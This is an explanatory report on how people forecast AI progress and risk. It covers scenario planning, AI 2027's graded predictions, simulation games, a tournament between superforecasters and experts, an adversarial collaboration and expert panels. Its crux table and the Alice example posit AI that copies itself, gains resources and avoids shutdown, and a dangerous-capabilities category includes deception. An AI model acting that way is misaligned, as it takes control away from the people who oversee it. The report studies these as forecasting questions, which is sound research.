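| | Few companies, governments share | Few companies, governments don't share | Freely available, governments share | Freely available, governments don't share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Useful | Useful | Wasteful | Wasteful |
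| Incident centre run with allies | Useful | Wasteful | Useful | Wasteful |
| Emergency teams for hospitals and power grids | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |

The emergency teams seem safe because they help in every scenario, but inspectors could still be the better choice. They would be if the planners were 95% sure that a few companies would stay in control, and if inspectors would then prevent ten times as much damage as emergency teams. The table can't show this because it doesn't include how likely each scenario is.

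*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) gives the usual argument for scenario planning, which is that the future is uncertain, so people must prepare for several plausible futures and not just the one they expect. Advocates also say that scenarios make planners less overconfident. Their favourite example is the oil company Shell, which used scenarios and coped well when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, said they used the method. Shell's success is weak evidence, though, because companies whose scenarios didn't help have no reason to publicise it. Paul Schoemaker, one of the method's best-known advocates, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004.

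### What scenarios do to people's judgments

Researchers can test whether scenarios change people's minds by asking for the same judgments before and after, without waiting decades. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three such experiments, all with students.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker 1993), business students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. That could improve calibration, since people's ranges tend to be too narrow. But the experiment had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the opposite. Psychology students who read one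 or more scenarios became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. The business students also knew more about their subject, so the control group may not fully explain the difference in results.

In the third experiment, published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf studied framing bias, which makes people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a safeguard that "stops 90% of attacks" can seem better than one that "lets 10% through". Scenario planning reduced this bias, and participants rated their own decisions more highly. The ratings are weak evidence, since people also expect discussion to help when it often doesn't. Reducing framing bias makes judgments more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

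Phadnis and colleagues then tested the method on practitioners in day-long workshops at three American transport agencies. Executives, planners and other specialists judged investments the agencies were considering, such as highways, rail lines and ports. At two of the workshops, each expert said privately whether the agency should make each investment over the next 30 years, and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after spending the morning on one, and a third time after spending the afternoon comparing all of them.

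At the second workshop, held at a port, scenarios led the experts to change 198 of 285 judgments (69%) by the end of the day, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. Nobody can yet say whether 81% was too high, because the investments are meant to serve the region for decades.

The results from the morning are more worrying, because experts tended to move towards investments that suited the scenario they were given. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. For investments that the group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all changed judgments. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts' advice shifted to fit their scenario even though getting that scenario rather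 than another told them nothing more about the real future. A ministry that briefs its whole AI panel on a single scenario should expect the panel's advice to shift in the same way.

Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgments after the morning session, compared with 71% for the whole group. This would be reassuring if their certainty reflected knowledge, but the experiment couldn't test that.

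The last workshop asked 27 experts to choose between more and less flexible ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure. Over the day, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. For an organisation facing unpredictable AI progress, this shift may be the most useful effect in the study. But there was no control group, because the agencies needed expert advice, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. Flexibility also has drawbacks.

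### Why detail makes a story convincing

A story can't be more likely than any one of its parts, because all of them must happen for the story to come true. People often judge as if it could be, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

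A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is plausible. In an invented five-step story about AI, a company automates its research, its lead grows, the government holds back, tests miss a dangerous flaw, and the company releases the system anyway. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, a reader will find each one plausible, but the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

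The ending is more likely than the whole story, which has a 17% chance, because a company might reach the same ending by another route. If the ending still has a 30% chance when the story doesn't happen as described, its total probability is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 42%.

Schoemaker thought this weakness might make scenarios useful, because the conjunction fallacy could counteract overconfidence. A manager who is sure that market share will stay between 18% and 22% reads a detailed account of how it falls to 10%, finds it believable, and widens the range. This is an improvement if the range was too narrow, but the same effect distorts an estimate of a single probability. If an official raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 5% after reading a gripping scenario, the official may not be able to tell whether the story revealed an overlooked route to catastrophe or its detail just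 made catastrophe seem more likely.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, departs from the usual method because its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates AI research and reaches superhuman AI during 2027, and it includes many dates and figures so that its predictions can be checked. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same premises.

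The scenario *AI 2027* drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises. The event page *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* describes a version of the exercise set in 2028, in which players take roles such as the US government, China, or the leadership or safety team of a leading AI company, and act out events month by month. A game like this can reveal a move by a government or a rival that the scenario's writers hadn't thought of. But because the exercises were one of several inputs, the scenario's record can't show how much they contributed.

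Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, and they added a note in November 2025 to clarify this. The most likely year can still have a low probability. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

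*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario authors' organisation, AI Futures Project, mainly measures how fast reality has moved compared with the story. The predicted rise on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. Overall, quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged across categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, largely because seven of them concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule.

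By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had dropped some expired predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly, so part of the improvement may come from the change in questions. The update also lists clear misses: China had not merged its companies' AI projects, the leading American companies were less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by then, and a survey used to track AI's importance to the public showed no increase.

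Three months later, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. The calculation covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. The August grading covers many more predictions, so the calculation doesn't replace it.

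The team had also published a forecasting model, which made it possible to measure the surprise. In August, even under the assumptions of the team's most aggressive member, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. A scenario without probabilities can still turn out to be early or late, but its error can't be measured in this way.

Pace also doesn't show whether the scenario beat an independent average. The nearest comparison is with a survey by AI Digest, whose respondents predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025. The real score was 81%, so both the survey and the scenario were too optimistic about that test. The respondents' forecast of the leading AI companies' combined revenue was too low by about half, while the scenario's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was nearly right. Two comparisons with different dates and definitions aren't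 enough to show which was more accurate. A fairer test would compare all the scenario's figures with survey medians and simple trend lines from April 2025, and outsiders would do the grading. Outside forecasters at FutureSearch had found the scenario far-fetched, but wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

Even a very good grade would mostly reflect the scenario's early predictions, which concern revenue, benchmarks, computing power and the speed of research. Accurate revenue forecasts provide little evidence about whether an AI company could keep control of a superhuman system.

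### Intelligence Rising

In simulation games, the players determine part of the scenario. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams, two running governments and two running technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort between projects. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with the help of dice.

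*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players were working in or training for AI development or governance.

Players spied on each other constantly and often said one thing in public while doing another in secret. Companies raced each other, and governments usually reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or share the most advanced AI, and players often broke the agreements they made. The losing side in a race often attacked the leader. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players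 came from backgrounds where people take those concerns seriously.

The conclusions come from the memories of three facilitators, who helped create the game and co-wrote the paper. Each wrote answers to three questions about what the games had taught them. They then sorted the answers into groups in a session led by a colleague who hadn't run the games. They could refresh their memories with forms filled in after play, but only for 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that the facilitators had regularly discussed their observations with each other, so their reflections aren't independent.

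A deeper problem is that some findings may just restate the game's rules. For example, the facilitators report that governments can fully nationalise AI companies in China but not in the West. But they make an American team that tries this pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Similarly, the designers built the game so that companies get ahead of any government that doesn't act early, and then observed that governments fall behind. Playing the game 43 times doesn't test these assumptions, just as running a risk model 43 times wouldn't test its parameters.

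Players' choices, such as their repeated refusal to delay, are better evidence than the consequences the facilitator decided would follow. Still, the players were trying to win a game with no real stakes, and many had to guess how a Chinese official or an American president would think. The facilitators noticed that players who were confident in a role didn't necessarily play it accurately.

Neither *AI 2027* nor the Intelligence Rising paper reports whether taking part made anyone's forecasts more accurate. The facilitators' impression is that players arrive fairly confident about how AI will progress and leave with more respect for the uncertainty. That may be true, but the students in the 1996 experiment became more confident after reading scenarios.

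It would not be hard to test whether simulation games improve forecasts about AI. An organiser with 400 volunteers could ask all of them for probabilities on twenty AI questions that resolve within a year, let a random half play, and then ask everyone again. Comparing scores would show whether the players improved more than those still waiting for their turn. The organiser should score each group's average forecast as well as the individual forecasts, since a game that gives everyone the same vivid memory could make their errors more alike. For exercises such as RAND's Day After AGI series, which simulates a meeting of top American security officials during an AI crisis, accuracy may matter less than whether officials find a workable response. Testing that would require a separate comparison with officials who spend the same hours reading a briefing.

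### Tying scenarios to scored questions

In 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who had helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, proposed in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that planners combine scenarios with forecasting. Planners would first write contrasting scenarios, then identify early signs of each and turn those signs into clusters of short-term questions. Forecasters would answer the questions and receive scores, and the planners would learn which scenario was becoming more likely before it fully developed.

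Suppose planners give a fast scenario for AI a 30% chance and a slow one 70%. They expect AI to pass a certain research test this year with 80% probability in the fast scenario and 40% in the slow one. If AI passes, the odds on the fast scenario double from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises its probability to 46%. If AI fails, the odds fall to 1:7, which lowers its probability to 12.5%.

The planners can learn something before the result is known. Their own figures imply a 52% chance that AI passes. If a good forecasting team says 70%, and disagrees with the planners only about which world we are in, its forecast implies a 75% chance of the fast world, because 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. But if the right figure for the slow world is 60% rather than 40%, the same forecast implies only a 50% chance of the fast world. Some expert surveys already ask for forecasts within stated scenarios, though these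 forecasts have the same scoring problem as other conditional forecasts.

Adding more questions helps less when their answers are correlated. Five results that each doubled the odds would raise the probability of the fast world from 30% to 93% if they were independent within each scenario. Five benchmark results from the same few models are far from independent, so a cluster should mix different kinds of signs, such as research speed, revenue, security failures and new laws. The scenarios also have to cover the possibilities. If none of them describes where the world is heading, the method will still raise the probability of the closest one.

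There seems to be no published experiment on whether combining scenarios with forecasting questions produces better forecasts or decisions than using either alone. In AI, the closest existing example may be the AI Digest survey, which, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The survey follows one view of the future, whereas Scoblic and Tetlock wanted questions that would distinguish between several. To do that for AI, someone who expects slow progress would have to write a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027*, and both sides would have to agree in advance on questions to which their scenarios give different answers.

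## Debates on AI risk between experts and superforecasters

In most of the experiments described so far, people's answers moved closer together after they learned one another's views. This hardly happened in two projects on AI risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute: a 2022 tournament with 169 people and a longer debate among 22 people in 2023.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the others were domain experts, including AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general.

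The tournament had four stages. People first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and later considered other teams' arguments. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' reasons. On AI, for example, teams argued about whether larger models would keep getting better, and whether an AI would make the effort to kill the millions of people in remote places.

Hadshar gives the final medians in an overview written with the institute. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population below 5,000.

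| Caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe implies, roughly, that superforecasters think 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and experts 25%. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the calculation suggests that the groups disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether one would end in extinction.

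Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

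The organisers describe no control group of experts and superforecasters who kept forecasting alone for the same four months. Without one, nobody can tell whether the debate made the forecasts better or worse than a second private attempt would have. The institute also surveyed educated members of the public who took no part in the debate, but they can't serve as a control because they also differed from the participants in skill and knowledge.

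Dropout makes the experts' medians harder to interpret. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The same reader suspects that the experts who signed up were already unusually open to strange ideas, since they had agreed to spend months debating human extinction with strangers. According to another comment, which quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI. The 3% median therefore comes from 29 people who volunteered and stayed, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given a different figure.

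Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the format of the question. In the survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied in the comments that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or had already thought about the question. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter here.

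### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. People scored well if those predictions were close to the groups' actual forecasts.

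Suppose Priya thinks the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is 10%, but predicts that the median estimate will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Tom thinks the risk is 0.4%, and predicts medians of 0.4% for superforecasters and 0.5% for experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Priya scores better overall because she was nearly right about both groups, and her own estimate of 10% doesn't affect her score.

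Reciprocal scoring relies on careful people drawing on the same evidence, so someone who can predict their answers probably knows that evidence too. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at it also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether this extends to distant events.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everybody makes. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035. Someone who predicted that median exactly would have earned a perfect reciprocal score for predicting the superforecasters' view, but AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

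The people with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less. Superforecasters, who were less worried, outscored the experts because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

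People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. This would have lowered their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI, so a low score is better evidence that someone misjudged the other participants than that they misjudged the risk from AI.

### The first 38 answers

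By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the results concern AI. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the outcomes that occurred:

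| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results mostly reflect language models improving faster than people expected, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If the four were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

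The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that experts are better forecasters in general.

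Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The typical participant did far better than the educated public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. This is evidence for pooling forecasts but not for debate, because we don't know how accurate the median would have been if the same people had never talked.

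Even the median forecast didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed no change. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited these rules. Still, an organisation that pays for a panel on such questions should also score forecasts from a trend line, which cost almost nothing to produce.

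The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but these results mean that an official can't settle the dispute about extinction by picking the participants who have forecast best so far.

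More of the questions resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The 2030 forecasts of catastrophe will be much less informative, because if no AI catastrophe has happened by then, the result will favour the superforecasters' 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003 to 1.

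### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because participants hadn't engaged with each other properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, split among a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous members. Another doubted that written comments were adequate for such a complex subject and had wanted calls.

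*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's attempt to fix this through an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on evidence that would change their minds. The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had written good reasons for their forecasts. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

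The participants worked for eight weeks and received hourly pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. Moderators from the institute ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in when the online discussion became hostile.

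These are the groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 167. Most of the narrowing came from the worried group, in which six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five people raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, although their mean fell.

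The debate doesn't account for all of this movement. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts gave this growing attention as their reason. Only one of the other three cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether 11 similar people who simply read the news for two months would have changed their forecasts as much.

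### Questions that might change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and asked participants how likely each event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. From those two answers and each participant's overall forecast, the organisers could calculate the risk if the event didn't happen.

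A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change a person's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average to her current 20%. By the project's measure, this would have been among the better questions for the worried group.

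The table shows median answers to five of the questions. The last two columns give the risk of an existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: worried, sceptics | Worried group's risk: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
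| Superforecasters as a group change their view of AI risk | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their opinions mattered a good deal to the worried group but not at all to the median sceptic.

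The first question was the best one for bringing the two sides together. If testers found those abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but the sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance that testers would find them. If testers didn't, neither side's forecast would change much. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

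Sceptics can't expect large changes in their forecasts. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because that possibility alone would contribute more than 0.1% to their current forecast. The weak cruxes therefore don't prove that sceptics are stubborn. Sceptics could still change their minds a great deal if something happened that they now think very unlikely.

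Some popular topics were not cruxes. The median person on either side wouldn't change their forecast because of rapid economic growth, or because governments required tests of AI models before release. A few years of economic data therefore probably won't settle the argument.

The organisers also didn't ask how people would react if several surprises happened together, which could matter much more than any one of them. The two sides may also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that "resists being shut down", a worried person may imagine one that fights off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless test result that technically counts.

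The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, even though most of the sceptics were superforecasters themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because the sceptics would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. That inference is reasonable if those people have looked at the evidence themselves. If they are all waiting for one another to change their minds, nobody may react to the evidence when it comes, much as people in an information cascade ignore their own evidence.

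### Why so few people changed their minds

Poor engagement may explain part of the tournament's result, but it is a weak explanation for the second project's. At the end of that project, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched. The worried group knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real examples. This evidence is limited because the organisers judged the match themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. In a stricter test, outside readers would guess which side had written each summary. Still, only severe misunderstanding could explain a gap of more than 160-fold.

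Different expectations about whether powerful AI is coming explain only part of the two sides' disagreement, and how much they explain depends on how powerful AI is defined. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The gap between the groups fell from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it remained even when both assumed the same technology. When the question assumed explosive economic growth from AI instead of AGI, the gap fell to threefold.

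Weak incentives may also explain why participants' forecasts did not move. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence like ideal statisticians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

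That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes much more capable than people. Someone with that belief would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Weak incentives could affect sceptics just as much, since nobody will hold them to their forecasts before 2100 either. To test which explanation is right, an organiser could randomly vary the reward for accuracy on questions that resolve in a few years and see whether people offered larger rewards respond more to opposing arguments.

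Participants may also have been right not to change their forecasts, because someone who has already found an argument weak has no reason to change their forecast on hearing it again. The worried participants worked on AI safety or related research and presumably knew many of the sceptics' objections, and the sceptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament.

The sceptics' final forecast of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that the worried group was right to say 20%. A sceptic who gave that group a 10% chance of being right would have to forecast at least 2%. A 0.6% chance seems low when the worried group consists of 11 well-informed people and the question is about the next 77 years. Several participants stressed how unreliable such distant forecasts are, which makes so small an allowance for error harder to defend.

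A sceptic can reasonably reply that the organisers sought out worried people. One can find 11 intelligent people who hold almost any view, so meeting them is little evidence that the view is correct, although their arguments could be. The worried group could say the same about the sceptics, though it faces less pressure to compromise. Giving the other side an even chance of being right would lower a worried participant's estimate from 20% to about 10%, but raise a sceptic's from 0.12% to about 10%, more than an eightyfold increase.

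Choosing people who strongly disagreed also made it less likely that anyone would change their mind. Undecided experts might respond to debate quite differently from the project's firmly committed participants. Even in adversarial collaborations between scholars on other subjects, clear changes of mind are a minority. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants' answers described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% called the matter complicated.

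Differences in world view probably explain more than any of these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The tournament results give some independent support for this explanation, because participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological threats. Different views of how fragile civilisation is would produce that pattern, but a dispute about AI alone wouldn't.

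If so, another eight weeks of discussion would probably not have helped much. People can share all their facts and still disagree about which past events resemble the arrival of powerful AI, and a workshop has no data to settle that. Averaging their forecasts doesn't settle it either, because the result depends mostly on the weight given to each side.

### What the two sides agreed on

The adversarial collaboration narrowed down what the two groups disagreed about. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. They also gave similar answers about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

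The groups differed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap, because they were still far apart on a less extreme outcome. The worried group gave a 32% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

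Few of the sceptics found their own numbers reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." In the tournament too, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. A government could therefore decide to pay for more AI safety research without settling the dispute. It would have to settle the dispute before deciding whether to halt AI development this year, because the case for such a drastic step depends on whether the danger is twenty years away or four hundred.

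## What expert panels on AI have predicted and how they scored

Two larger panels have surveyed hundreds of experts about AI without requiring weeks of debate. Members of the AI Delphi saw one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer monthly surveys separately. The Delphi's experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, while LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. Most of that difference comes from how each panel defined a catastrophe.

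### How the Delphi reached its figures

The Delphi held one round a month from September to November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or referred, 163 took part. The organisers could not track the response rate for the other 40% of the panel, who came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

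Experts also chose which of the 24 risks to rate, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. A specialist in cyberattacks knows more about them than other people do, but may have chosen the field because it seemed dangerous. But self-selection doesn't always push estimates up. Overreliance on AI came eighth of the 24 when the whole panel named its biggest concerns, but only 20th in the severity ratings from people who felt qualified to judge it.

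For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" safeguards, which the organisers described only as cost-effective. These are the average chances of a catastrophe for four of the risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
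|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states.

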